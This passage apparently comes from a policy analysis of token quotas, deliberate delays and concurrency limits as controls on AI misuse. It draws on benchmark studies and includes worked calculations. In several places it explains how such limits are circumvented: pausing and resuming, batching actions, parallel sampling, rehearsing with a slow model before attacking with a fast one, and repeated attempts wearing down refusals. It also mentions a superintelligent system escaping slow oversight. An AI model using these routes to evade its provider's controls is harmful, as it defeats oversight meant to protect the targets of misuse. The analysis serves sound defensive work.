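| One expert question at the usual budget | 64,000 | 78 a day | 260 a day | 104,000 a day |
| One cyber attempt at AISI's smaller budget | 2.5 million | 2 a day | 7 a day | 2,700 a day |
| The Last Ones, at the smallest budget that sufficed | 30 million | 1 in 6 days | 1 in 2 days | 220 a day |
| One cyber attempt at AISI's larger budget | 50 million | 1 in 10 days | 1 in 3 days | 130 a day |
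| Rebuilding a large program, weeks of human work | 1 billion | 1 in 200 days | 1 in 60 days | 7 a day |

A $500 quota would not affect someone who only asks questions, however dangerous the answers. It would allow one attempt at a 20-hour network attack every two days, which is slow for a criminal group with hundreds of targets but enough for someone with a single target. It would largely prevent work that needs a billion tokens. The $200,000 cap would stop none of the tasks in the table. Anthropic's per-minute limits are even looser for this purpose. Even in the lowest published tier, the limit of 2 million input tokens a minute would allow 57 attempts a day at 50 million tokens each if the provider had cached none of the input.

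Agents reuse most of their input. One successful run in the power electronics experiment made 153 requests, and its input grew to 164,000 tokens per request. Each request typically contained 2,900 new tokens that the computer had to process. A quota on all tokens therefore restricts agents more tightly than an equal quota on new tokens, although the computation is the same.

A quota also makes a long task take longer but does not necessarily stop it. An agent that can continue from a summary of its earlier work can pause when the day's tokens run out and resume the next morning. To reproduce the losses that AISI measured, the provider would have to cap the tokens spent on each task, but it sees only requests and cannot easily tell where one task ends and the next begins.

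### Why a fixed cap loosens over time

If a task needs *g* times fewer tokens each year, a cap of *B* tokens next year will allow as much as a cap of *gB* allows now. A tenfold cut loses its effect after 1/log₁₀ *g* years.

McFadyen and colleagues estimated how many fewer output tokens the newest models needed than the oldest ones on tasks they could solve. The models tested on capture-the-flag tasks were released over a year, and those tested on the other tasks over ten months. The last column assumes that the same pace continues, but a single year of data is too little to establish that.

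| Benchmark | Saving, oldest to newest model | Time to undo a tenfold cut |
|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag tasks | 4.0 times fewer tokens | 20 months |
| HealthBench Hard | 2.0 times | 3 years |
| TerminalBench | 1.5 times | 5 years |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 1.2 times | 9 years |
| FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam | No significant change | No estimate |

The compute saving is largest for hacking, where a provider would most want the cap to stay effective. But AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30 per cent of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

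These savings understate the problem for a provider that keeps the same cap when it replaces its model, because new models also solve tasks that older ones could not solve at any tested budget. With a fixed limit of 2.5 million tokens, the time horizon on AISI's cyber tasks has doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, the horizon would grow from 2 hours to 14 hours in about 13 months, so a twentyfold cut in the token budget would delay that ability by little more than a year. The delay may be shorter, because AISI reported in May 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were well ahead of the trend. They solved nearly all of the longest tasks in the set within 2.5 million tokens, so the cap barely limited them on those tasks.

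Further training can also reduce the number of tokens a model needs. *FC-SWE* (2026) trained a model to recover from its own failed attempts at programming tasks. The model then needed about 3.15 million tokens per task to solve half of the tasks, down from 8.22 million.

Better surrounding software can have a similar effect without any change to the model. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes software that directs a coding agent through long research tasks. On a task to speed up a small program, it matched a rival system's best result with 67.9 million tokens instead of 986.3 million. A customer who made that switch would get 14 times as much from the same quota, so a cap calibrated with one customer's software may be much too loose for another's. On four other tasks, however, the new software was behind the best rival after a quarter of the tokens and ahead only at the end, so a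 tight cap can cancel the benefit of software designed for long runs.

Falling prices also loosen a spending cap, since $500 then buys more tokens. To keep a limit effective, a provider therefore has to remeasure the curve of ability against compute for each new model, using the best available software, and lower the cap accordingly.

### Does inference scaling support caps on inference?

Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, argued that legal thresholds based on training compute fail if users can make up for less training with more compute at inference. Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, cited estimates that ten times as much inference improves performance about as much as 3 to 10 times as much training compute. He turned these into a rule of thumb:

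effective training compute, in powers of ten = actual training compute + 0.7 × added inference compute

By this rule, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations and given 10,000 times the usual inference compute performs like one trained with almost 10²⁷. Its training compute is still below the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ operations.

Under the same rule, capping inference can offset growth in training compute, but the cuts have to be large. To offset a tenfold increase in training compute, a provider would have to cut inference by a factor of 10^(1/0.7), or about 27. Ord reported that the training compute of leading models had grown about fivefold a year from 2020 to 2024. To cancel that growth, providers would have had to cut inference tenfold every year.

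The rule is also an average over very different tasks. Ord expected extra inference to help most on tasks where a computer can check the solution or that take people a long time, and he noted that many methods reach a plateau where more compute stops helping. AISI's results fit both points. A cap would therefore reduce ability most on long, checkable work such as hacking, and least on questions that a model can answer from memory.

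Ord thought it would be difficult to repair the laws by counting inference as well, because the threshold would then depend on how someone used a model instead of identifying which models are dangerous. This objection is weaker for a hosted model, because the provider already meters every use and can impose a cap without a legal definition of a dangerous model. It is stronger against an account quota, which lets a customer do what worried Ord and apply an enormous amount of inference to a few important tasks. At the illustrative price above, $500 buys 500 million tokens, so a customer could use ten times AISI's larger cyber budget on a single task and stay within the lowest cap.

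Ord's argument also depends on when the inference takes place. He considered a second possibility, in which companies use large amounts of inference during training to produce better material for the next model to learn from. The next model would then need only a short answer to do what its predecessor could do only with a long search. DeepMind used this method for its Go program AlphaGo Zero, repeatedly training it to predict the moves it had found by searching. A cap on customers' tokens would not remove an ability acquired this way, because the company would already have done the search during training.

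## When does a slower response make a model less capable?

Unlike a quota, a deliberate delay doesn't reduce the number of tokens customers get. It makes a model less capable only when there is a deadline or a faster rival. Without either, a mathematical proof or a recipe for a poison is just as useful a day later.

A slower response can make a model less capable at tasks where other people and machines keep acting while it computes, such as trading stocks, playing video games or intruding on a computer network while a security team tries to lock it out. An answer that suited the situation when the model began may be useless when it arrives.

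### Dependent steps under a delay

An agent has to wait through the delay again at every step that depends on the one before, as in the search for one error through 50 files. If a task takes *s* such steps of *t* seconds each, and the provider adds *d* seconds to each, the task needs at least *s*(*t* + *d*) seconds. For 200 steps of 20 seconds, the minimum is about 67 minutes without a delay and 200 minutes with a 40-second delay at each step. Real tasks take longer because the agent also waits for programs to run and pages to load.

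Whether the extra 133 minutes matter depends on the deadline. Suppose an intruder's agent needs those 200 steps to reach a company's customer records, and the security team will cut it off after 90 minutes. Without a delay, the agent finishes with 23 minutes to spare. It fails if the delay per step exceeds *D*/*s* − *t*, where *D* is the deadline in seconds. Here that threshold is 7 seconds. If the security team takes two days to notice the intruder, the delay has to exceed 14 minutes per step.

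A fixed delay slows short steps proportionally more than long ones. A 40-second delay triples the length of a 20-second step but adds only 7 per cent to a step in which the model reasons for ten minutes. Users can therefore avoid part of the slowdown by asking for more work in each reply. With this delay, an agent that takes 200 actions one at a time, at 20 seconds each, needs 200 minutes. If it plans four actions per reply, and each reply takes four times as long to compute, it needs 50 replies of 120 seconds each, or 100 minutes, but it commits to three of every four actions before seeing the result of the previous one.

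A 40-second delay on each request would have added 102 minutes to the power electronics agent's 153-request run if the agent had sent the requests one after another.

### GPT-3.5 and StarCraft II

In 2024 a researcher tested deliberate delay on GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model that was already old by then. The model played a text version of StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players gather resources, build bases and armies, and fight without taking turns. Software described the state of the game in words. GPT-3.5 summarized its position and listed its next actions, which went into a queue. The researcher delayed each reply by a multiple of the average response time, which was 6.15 seconds, and did not change the model's weights. The opponent was the game's own scripted player at its easiest setting.

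| Added delay | Average time per reply | Games won out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 seconds | 10 |
| 100% | 12.3 seconds | 10 |
| 200% | 18.5 seconds | 9 |
| 300% | 24.6 seconds | 7 |
| 400% | 30.8 seconds | 2 |
| 500% | 36.9 seconds | 0 |

GPT-3.5 lost one of ten games when its replies took three times as long as usual, and all ten when they took six times as long. Ten games are too few to show exactly where the win rate drops, since seven wins and two wins are both compatible with a true win rate of about one half. In one losing game, the model detected the enemy's attack and ordered more troops and defences. By then it had 12,120 unspent minerals (the game's currency) and an army of 32 worker units, and it could not replace its lost buildings quickly enough.

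The game's normal pace handicapped the model even without an added delay. In an earlier study, in which the game waited for each reply, GPT-3.5 beat a much stronger scripted opponent in 11 of 20 games. When the researcher let the game run in real time, the model's win rate against that opponent fell to zero.

One critic objected that the experiment understated what a slowed model could do. A slow StarCraft player should concentrate on its economy and on defences that fire automatically, rather than control individual units closely as a fast player does. GPT-3.5 had never trained at the slower pace, so it may have lost partly because it did not know how to play slowly. The critic argued that such losses therefore don't prove a delayed model is safe, and recommended training agents from scratch at many different speed ratios in a game as simple as Pong.

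The researcher replied that the objection might hold for models whose ability comes mainly from training, but perhaps not for later models that reason at length before they act. A good enough reasoner could work out that it was too slow and change its strategy without further training. The researcher expected such models to be the most vulnerable to delay, because so much of their ability comes from reasoning during use. But the reply partly supports the critic, since a model that adapts by reasoning should lose less from a given delay than GPT-3.5 did.

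### Game-playing agents with built-in limits

DeepMind's AlphaStar, an earlier StarCraft II system, helps separate the effect of slowness from that of an unfamiliar pace. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues report in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* that they set a rate limit of 22 non-duplicate actions in any five seconds, and that in matches AlphaStar acted about 110 milliseconds after each observation. It still ranked above 99.8 per cent of active human players.

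In smaller experiments, both tighter and looser action limits made the agent significantly weaker. Looser limits may have done so because the agent spent its training on fine control of its units instead of learning varied strategies. This explanation implies that the agents trained under the changed limits, so an unfamiliar pace cannot explain their weakness under tighter ones.

In 2018, however, OpenAI raised the reaction time of OpenAI Five, its system for playing the team game Dota 2, from 80 to 200 milliseconds and saw no evidence that its play changed. The system's play depended more on teamwork than on reflexes. According to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), it eventually reacted within 167 to 267 milliseconds, compared with about 250 for people in laboratory tests. It beat the reigning world champions in both games of their match. The extra tenth of a second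 did little harm in a game that lasts half an hour, but it was far shorter than the 30-second delay at which GPT-3.5 failed.

### Language models in worlds that keep moving

Researchers have since tested much stronger language models on real-time tasks. *Win Fast or Lose Slow* (2025) describes "latency-sensitive" decisions, whose results depend on both speed and quality, and introduces tests based on high-frequency trading and a fighting game.

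*Gym-Anything-RT* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2026) is the closest modern counterpart to the StarCraft experiment, but it changes the speed of the world instead of the model. It introduces 100 short visual games, including one in which the model has to enter a code on a keyboard whose keys keep moving. GPT-6 Astra passed 9 per cent of the games at normal speed, 17 per cent when they ran four times slower, 48 per cent at sixteen times slower and 57 per cent at sixty-four times slower. It passed 75 per cent when each game paused until the model acted.

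The same figures can be read as the effect of slowing a model down. A model fast enough to pass 57 per cent of these games would pass 9 per cent if it were made 64 times slower.

The benefit of extra reasoning also depended on the speed of the games. At normal speed, Astra scored 8 per cent with low effort and 9 per cent with extra-high effort. Extra-high effort was 15 points better when the games ran 64 times slower, and 17 points better when they paused. A delay can therefore cancel the benefit of a larger token budget, even though the customer still pays for the tokens.

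Aggarwal and Welleck designed their games to make timing essential and had AI agents search for shortcuts, such as a brake that would stop the moving parts, so the losses are probably larger than a delay would cause in most work. *Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests models on more everyday problems, with 30 tasks on imitation websites, such as winning an auction or buying a ticket before it sells out, and 20 games. Models lost most of their successes there too. The table gives results at high or extra-high reasoning effort.

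| Test | Model | World pauses for the model | World keeps running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggarwal and Welleck | GPT-6 Astra | 75% | 9% |
| Tang and colleagues | Claude Opus 5 | 70% | 14% |
| Tang and colleagues | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 70% | 24% |
| Tang and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol | 58% | 8% |

Tang and colleagues also tried an artificial clock that advanced by a fixed amount for each token the model wrote, regardless of the computers' actual speed. Such a clock works like a deliberate delay that grows with the length of the answer. At low reasoning effort, Claude Opus 5 completed 62 per cent of the tasks when time was not counted, 44 per cent at 64 tokens a second, and 30 per cent at 32 tokens a second, which doubles the delay. The corresponding figures for Kimi K3 were 60, 24 and 22 per cent. Doubling the delay therefore reduced Claude's successes by about a third but made almost no difference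 to Kimi, which had already lost most of its successes at 64 tokens a second.

An AI judge attributed 41 per cent of the failures under the real clock to poor handling of time, such as thinking for too long or acting at the wrong moment. Many of the other failures were unfinished attempts or mistakes in operating the screen.

A fast reply also helps little if the model chooses badly. *LOLPlay* (Yu, 2026) tested three models on 36 tasks in the online battle game League of Legends. At low effort, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash took 2.8 seconds per request and completed two tasks, whereas GPT-6 Astra took 7.5 seconds and completed nine. At high effort, Astra took 16.7 seconds and completed six. The drop from nine to six is only weak evidence of what a delay alone would do, because a difference of three tasks could be chance and effort changed along with speed.

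A model that is slower than a person does not always do worse. Tang and colleagues gave their tasks to 27 people, who succeeded in 72 per cent of attempts at the games, while the best AI agent succeeded in 32 per cent. In the games, people acted every 0.87 seconds on average and the agents every 2.9 to 11.1 seconds. But on the web tasks, people succeeded in only 7 per cent of attempts and Astra in 52 per cent, perhaps because people needed longer to understand unfamiliar rules. A delay that makes a model slower than a person at clicking may still leave it faster at reading a page of instructions and deciding what to do.

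### Preparing actions in advance

A slow model can recover some of the capability it loses by doing its thinking before it has to act. When Aggarwal and Welleck allowed Astra to write and run code, its pass rate in the live games rose from 9 to 31 per cent. In the moving-keyboard game, Astra wrote a program that found the keys in an image and clicked them within 200 milliseconds. Astra replied no faster than before, but it no longer had to reply before every click. GPT-6 Luna, a weaker model, improved only from 1 to 5 per cent.

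Astra's programs are the kind of adaptation the StarCraft researcher expected from better reasoners. They also support the critic's warning that testing an unprepared model can understate what a slowed one could do. But 31 per cent is still far below the 75 per cent Astra reached with the games paused. Models also do not always adapt, even when the deadline is clear. In a board game that allowed ten seconds per move, Gemini 3.8 Flash noted the limit but kept rechecking its coordinates and answered after 12.5 seconds.

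Another model can also do the fast part of the work. *The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-6.1 Sol, which needed about 19 seconds per reply, with Jev, a model that chooses from a list of actions in about half a second. When the games paused, Sol did better in five of six types of game. In live games, Sol averaged 1.5 points out of 100 and Jev averaged 13.5.

Pan and colleagues then had Sol study Jev's failures between games, test corrections in paused games and write instructions for Jev to follow. After two rounds, Jev averaged 24.2 points without any help from Sol during play. Instructions based on the failures alone did not raise Jev's average. In the first round, Jev's average rose substantially only when Sol had tested its corrections and Jev had practised with the draft instructions.

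A delay on Sol would have slowed this preparation without affecting the games that followed. An attacker could likewise rehearse on a copy of the target's system with a slow, capable model, then run the live attack with a fast one. The fast model might come from another company or run on the attacker's own machine, so the first provider's delay would not affect it. Preparation is much less useful if the attacker cannot rehearse, or if the defenders do something unexpected.

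Other designs divide the work during the task. The agent in *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) combined quick reactions with slower planning, and as time pressure rose, it outperformed agents that used only one of the two. In *Reflex First, Reflect Later* (Zheng, Mao and colleagues, 2025), a language model stored its subgoals in advance so that the agent needed to consult it less often. In terms of the formula *s*(*t* + *d*), both designs reduce the number of steps that have to wait for the slow model.

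### Time to notice and intervene

The main safety argument for delay is that people cannot supervise an agent that acts faster than they can follow. If an agent takes a step every 20 seconds, a reviewer has three decisions to check each minute. Adding 40 seconds to each step reduces this to one. But if a user runs three delayed agents at once, the reviewer has as much to check as before, so the provider would also have to limit how many agents each user can run at the same time.

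A delay also gives people more time to respond to an alarm. Suppose the harm occurs at step *s*, an alarm sounds at step *k*, and people need *R* seconds to stop the agent. They can stop it in time if (*s* − *k*)(*t* + *d*) is greater than *R*. If the harm occurs at step 200 and the alarm sounds at step 150, the remaining steps take 17 minutes without the delay and 50 minutes with it, so a team that needs half an hour can stop the agent only with the delay. If the alarm sounds at step 190, the team has ten minutes even with the delay, which is too short, so an earlier alarm can help more than a longer delay.

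The calculation assumes somebody is watching the agent and can recognize what it is doing. If nobody raises an alarm, the delay only postpones the harm.

Delaying a model's responses to an agent carrying out an intrusion gives defenders more time only if the agent needs the model for each remaining step. If the agent has already started a program that copies files, the program continues at full speed while the model's next reply is delayed. The defenders must also not depend on the delayed model. A security team that uses the same service to investigate the intrusion would lose time at every step of its work unless the provider exempted it.

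People also need time to understand what they see. Their poor results on the timed web tasks suggest that this can take much longer than a physical reaction. A delay of a few seconds may be too short for a supervisor who has to reconstruct an agent's plan from its last fifty actions.

The StarCraft researcher's more ambitious argument was that people or weaker AI systems could check a stronger model if it ran slowly enough for them to keep up. The researcher did not think that slow computers alone could contain a superintelligent system, which might find a way out given enough time, and accepted that slowing a model might not help at all if the gap in ability were too large. More time to read a plan does little for a supervisor who cannot recognize that the plan is dangerous. The StarCraft games showed that a delayed model can lose to a weak opponent, but they did not test this kind of supervision,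 because nobody had to judge whether the model's plans were safe.

Stock exchanges provide an example of a delay that allows time for a prepared response. IEX, an American exchange, holds incoming orders for 350 millionths of a second, which is known as a speed bump. During that time, its computers can update waiting orders whose prices are tied to the wider market. Without the speed bump, a faster trader could see a price change elsewhere and trade against those orders before the exchange had updated them.

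Such a short delay is enough because the response is automatic and the exchange's own updates bypass the speed bump. An AI provider could similarly hold each answer for a few seconds while software checks the request, but a person would need minutes or hours to check it.

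## How much do parallel attempts recover?

A deliberate delay slows every attempt at a task, but a user can start many attempts at once, which researchers call parallel sampling. A language model usually picks its tokens partly at random, so attempts at the same task can differ, and one may succeed where others fail. Coverage, also written pass@*k*, is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is correct.

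### The coverage formula

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, regardless of what happens in the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, and all *k* fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so

coverage = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If a task has a 2 per cent success rate, the probability that 100 attempts all fail is 0.98^100, or about 13 per cent, so the coverage (the chance that at least one attempt succeeds) is about 87 per cent. The user needs 35 attempts for an even chance of success and 228 for a 99 per cent chance.

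If all 100 attempts run at once, a delay holds the user up no longer than it would for one. The attempts still use 100 times as many tokens, so parallel sampling gets around a delay but not a quota. Even a $500 quota may allow many attempts, though. At $1 per million tokens, it buys 200 cyber attempts at AISI's smaller budget, enough for a 98 per cent chance of at least one success on a task with a 2 per cent success rate per attempt.

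Repeated attempts also wear down a model's refusals.

### Large Language Monkeys

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, gave the first broad measurements of coverage. They generated up to 10,000 attempts per problem in mathematics, programming contests and formal proofs, and up to 250 per task in SWE-bench Lite, which asks a model to fix reported faults in real software. They used the number of correct attempts at each problem to calculate the chance that *k* attempts picked at random would include a correct one.

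On SWE-bench Lite, the open-weight model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9 per cent of the tasks with one attempt and 56 per cent with 250. The best system at the time solved 43 per cent with one attempt. These models are now long out of date, but the pattern in the results is still useful. The last column of the table shows the result of applying the coverage formula to the average single-attempt success rate.

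| Model and benchmark | One attempt | Number of attempts | Measured coverage | Coverage by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, SWE-bench Lite | 15.9% | 5 | 29.6% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, SWE-bench Lite | 15.9% | 250 | 56% | over 99.9% |
| Gemma-2B, CodeContests (programming contests) | 0.02% | 10,000 | 7.1% | 86% |
| Pythia-160M, MATH (mathematics problems) | 0.27% | 10,000 | 57% | over 99.9% |

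Measured coverage is far below the formula's prediction in every row. Parallel sampling is therefore less powerful than the formula suggests, but so is a cap on attempts. Cutting DeepSeek's attempts from 250 to 5 would remove 98 per cent of the computation, but the model would still solve more than half of the tasks it solves with 250.

Many attempts with a weak model can also replace one attempt with a strong model. Five DeepSeek attempts at every task cost $10.80. One attempt at every task cost $39 with GPT-4o, which solved 24 per cent, and $51 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which solved 26.7 per cent. A cap on the two stronger models would have done little to stop a user who could switch to the cheaper one. But repeated attempts cannot help a model whose success rate is effectively zero. Brown and colleagues tested eight Pythia models on CodeContests, and none solved any problem, even with 10,000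 attempts at each.

### Why measured curves are shallower

The formula applies to a single task with a fixed success rate, but a benchmark's average combines easy and hard tasks. Suppose a model has a 4 per cent chance of solving each of half the tasks and no chance of solving the rest. Its average success rate is 2 per cent, but 100 attempts at each task give a coverage of 49 per cent, not the 87 per cent the formula gives for that average. If the model always solves two tasks in a hundred and never solves the others, coverage stays at 2 per cent however many attempts it makes.

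Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, prove that differences in difficulty between tasks can only lower coverage below the formula's value. The chance that every attempt fails, (1 − *p*)^*k*, is a convex function of *p* (its graph curves upwards), so its average over many tasks is at least as large as its value at the average *p*. The model therefore fails at least as many tasks as the formula predicts.

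The shortfall depends mostly on the hardest tasks. If success rates follow a beta distribution, a standard model for varying probabilities, the share of tasks still unsolved after *k* attempts eventually falls in proportion to *k*^−*α*. A small *α* means many tasks are very hard. Halving the unsolved share then takes 2^(1/*α*) times as many attempts, which is four times as many for *α* = 1/2 and sixteen times for *α* = 1/4. If every task had a 2 per cent success rate, each halving would take only about 35 more attempts.

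Brown and colleagues had already fitted a similar slow curve, coverage ≈ exp(*ak*^*b*), with negative *a* and *b*. A curve of this form through DeepSeek's results for 1 and 250 attempts predicts 27 per cent for five attempts, close to the measured 29.6 per cent. The fit was poor for some other models and tasks. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, attribute the curve to the large number of very hard problems in a benchmark. Each problem follows the simple formula, but the benchmark as a whole improves much more slowly. They report that this explanation lets them forecast the rate of improvement with 100 to 10,000 times less computation. A provider could use such a forecast to estimate what a customer with a large quota would achieve without running every attempt.

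Attempts may also share errors, for example because the model misreads a question the same way each time. A misreading that recurs in every session makes the question harder for the model, so the success rate *p* already includes it. Bay and Yearick looked for any further dependence in records of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model that had attempted each of 500 mathematics problems 256 times per session, over five sessions. After accounting for difficulty, the remaining dependence was 0.0007 on a scale from 0 (independent attempts) to 1 (identical outcomes). That is too small to matter, but these attempts were separate answers to the same prompt, and agents that all start from the same mistaken plan could fail together far more often.

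### Choosing among the attempts

Coverage counts a task as solved if any attempt is correct, even if the user cannot tell which one. A verifier is a test, program or person that can recognize a correct attempt, so the user can pick it out. Programmers can run tests, and mathematicians can use software that checks formal proofs. Without a verifier, a user might take the most common answer or ask another model to score the answers.

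Neither method improved much with additional attempts. When Brown and colleagues raised the number of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's attempts on MATH from 100 to 10,000, coverage rose from 82.9 to 98.4 per cent, but the accuracy of the best method of choosing an answer rose only from 40.5 to 41.4 per cent. In the records of the smaller Llama model, coverage reached 88 per cent with 256 attempts, while voting levelled off at 45 per cent after about 64.

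Bay and Yearick explain why voting stops improving. With enough attempts, the most common answer in the sample is the one the model is most likely to give. If the model gives the correct answer 30 per cent of the time and the same wrong answer 40 per cent of the time, the wrong answer wins a large enough vote almost every time, whereas a single attempt would be right 30 per cent of the time. If the other 70 per cent of attempts gave many different wrong answers, the correct one would win. On more than half of the problems that the small Llama model solved by voting, less than half of its attempts were correct.

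Coverage keeps rising after voting levels off, towards the share of problems that the model has any chance of solving. A limit of 100 attempts per problem would therefore make little difference to someone who relies on a vote, but it could matter a good deal to someone who can check every attempt. The evidence comes from small, old models and problems with short answers, so the level-off point of 64 attempts may not apply to current models or longer work.

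Verifiers also make mistakes. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3 per cent of the SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that gave inconsistent results. For 35 of 122 CodeContests problems, the tests rejected solutions that the dataset listed as correct. The opposite mistake, accepting a wrong attempt, is harder to overcome by repetition. Suppose 2 per cent of attempts are correct, and a verifier accepts all of them along with 5 per cent of the wrong ones. Out of 100 attempts, it accepts about two correct ones and five wrong ones, so about 29 per cent of the accepted attempts are correct. Making 1,000 attempts produces ten times as many of both, which leaves that percentage unchanged.

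*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) advises people who use automated verification for safety-related decisions to remeasure its error rates whenever they change the model that generates the attempts. It also warns them not to assume that a majority vote of AI judges will converge on the truth, because adding judges may contribute little new information. Bay and Yearick cite a study of nine judge models whose errors were so strongly correlated that their votes were worth about two independent ones.

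Parallel attempts are more useful for some kinds of misuse than for others because the user needs a way to check which attempts worked. An intruder can see whether an attempt to break into a computer system has worked, although each attempt on a live system may alert its defenders. Someone with 100 proposed designs for a dangerous chemical would have to test them in a laboratory, and more model output wouldn't speed up that testing.

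### Many attempts or one long one

A user can also make attempts in sequence, showing the model its earlier work each time, but a delay slows this approach more than it slows parallel attempts. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods at equal numbers of solutions, using models from the Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 families on 30 competition mathematics questions and 167 programming questions. Parallel sampling, which a delay hardly affects, generally did better.

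Gu and colleagues considered three possible reasons why parallel sampling did better than sequential attempts. The first was that parallel sampling ends with a vote or a test that picks the best solution, but adding the same step to the sequential attempts at most narrowed the gap. The second was that sequential attempts involve longer inputs. But Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 63.2 per cent of programming questions with a single attempt when 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code preceded each question, compared with 62.2 per cent without the code. The remaining explanation was that a model explores fewer alternatives when it sees its earlier solutions.

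The solutions support this explanation. On a similarity scale where identical texts score 1, Gemini 2.5 Flash's programs averaged 0.88 when it wrote them in parallel and 0.96 when it wrote them in sequence. In one mathematics problem, Qwen3-14B answered 147 instead of 735 in two consecutive attempts, with almost the same reasoning. The models also reasoned for less time when they could see earlier solutions, so the same number of solutions did not take the same amount of computation.

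Better feedback helped the sequential attempts. When Gu and colleagues showed the models their errors on all the tests, including those normally hidden, sequential sampling caught up with parallel sampling for Gemini 2.5 Flash and the larger of two DeepSeek models, but not for the smaller one. Users rarely have such complete tests before solving the problem, although a programmer repairing existing software may come close.

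*When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (Hasan, Jain and Samin, 2026) compared the methods at equal token budgets, using newer models and harder problems. The researchers gave four models 57 math Olympiad problems that required full proofs. Each trial had a budget of 1.6 million output tokens, divided into eight blocks of 200,000. The model could use all eight blocks in one long attempt or split them among up to eight separate attempts.

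In their account, solving a problem means finding a workable strategy and then carrying it out. Let *α* now be the chance of finding a strategy in any block, and let *ε*(*m*) be the chance of completing the proof within *m* blocks, counting the block in which the model finds the strategy. The chance of success within *K* blocks is then

*s*(*K*) = Σ *α*(1 − *α*)^(*k* − 1) × *ε*(*K* − *k* + 1), summed over *k* from 1 to *K*

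If the model always completes a proof in the block where it finds the strategy, eight one-block attempts have the same chance of success as one eight-block attempt. The long attempt does better when strategies are rare and proofs take longer to complete. Suppose the model has a 1 per cent chance of finding a strategy in each block, completes the proof in the same block half the time, and otherwise completes it in the next. The eight-block attempt then succeeds 7.3 per cent of the time, while at least one of the eight one-block attempts succeeds 3.9 per cent of the time, because half of the short attempts that find a strategy end before the model completes the proof.

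The models differed in how much time they needed to carry out a strategy. Given a hint of at most 25 words describing a workable strategy, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 66 per cent of its proofs within one block and 89 per cent within eight. GPT-5.5 completed 95 per cent within one block, so a longer attempt could help it much less.

Hasan and colleagues also asked whether a model should spend one more block on an unfinished attempt or start again. For each model, the table gives the average number of solved trials, out of 171, lost by following a fixed policy instead of making the better choice on every problem.

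| Model | Loss from always continuing | Loss from always restarting |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.24 | 3.14 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.14 | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.10 | 1.19 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 9.74 | 0.57 |

Continuing was slightly better than restarting for Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, and slightly worse for GPT-5.5. With only three trials per problem, differences of about one trial are weak evidence. Muse Spark 1.2 did much better when it restarted. In 38 of its 171 long attempts, Muse stopped early because its own checks had found no gaps, even though the grader had not accepted any of its proofs.

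A delay would therefore hinder users most on problems that need a long chain of reasoning after the model has found the right idea. Users could still run many short attempts in parallel to find the idea, then continue only the promising ones.

### Why a delay alone does not cap throughput

Throughput is the amount of output per unit of time over all requests together. Its relation to delay follows from Little's law, a result from the mathematics of queues:

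requests in progress = arrival rate × latency

Suppose a customer sends 50 requests a minute and each takes 60 seconds. Since each request stays open for one minute, an average of 50 are in progress at any moment. A customer who can keep 50 requests open therefore still gets 50 answers a minute despite the delay.

If the provider adds a nine-minute delay, each request takes ten minutes and the customer needs 500 requests in progress. The first answer arrives nine minutes later than before, but after that answers arrive at the same rate as before, 50 a minute.

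Large customers already run very many requests at once. Meta's job of 1.1 billion requests in a day averaged about 12,700 a second. If the average request took ten seconds, about 127,000 were in progress at any moment.

Ordinary rate limits also let a customer run many agents at once. Anthropic's lowest published tier allows 400,000 output tokens a minute for Claude Opus 5.5. If each request takes a minute and produces 4,000 tokens, and the provider has cached most of the input, the customer can run 100 agents at the same time. If each request were delayed by nine minutes, the same limit would allow 1,000 agents until they reached the monthly spending cap.

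### What a concurrency limit adds

A concurrency limit stops the customer from making up for a delay by opening more requests. A limit of 50 requests at a time would not affect a customer who sends 50 one-minute requests a minute. But if a delay added nine minutes to each request, that customer would get only five answers a minute.

The next table shows how this affects coverage. Each attempt has a 2 per cent chance of success and consists of 60 dependent requests of 20 seconds each, so it takes 20 minutes. A delay of 40 seconds per request triples that time to an hour. The customer's quota allows 100 attempts, and the attempts are independent.

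| Control | Coverage after 30 minutes | After 2 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quota only | 87% | 87% | 87% |
| Quota and delay | 0% | 87% | 87% |
| Quota and concurrency limit of 4 | 8% | 38% | 87% |
| Quota, delay and concurrency limit of 4 | 0% | 15% | 86% |

The delay alone prevents success within 30 minutes but makes no difference after two hours. The combination has a strong effect at two hours, when the customer has finished only eight attempts. It has almost no effect after a day, because by then the customer has had time for 96 of the 100 attempts. Only a smaller quota would lower the figures in the last column.

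For this to work, a provider would need to limit the length of each answer, because customers can put several tasks into one request. It would also need to keep a faster model from raising throughput under the same concurrency limit. It could do this by releasing every answer at a fixed time after the request, instead of adding a fixed delay to the computation time.

### What stays slow

Large projects usually combine work that agents can share with steps that have to wait for one another. Suppose a project needs *S* hours of dependent steps and *P* hours of work that *n* agents can divide equally. If a delay makes every step *r* times as long, the project takes

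*r* × (*S* + *P*/*n*) hours

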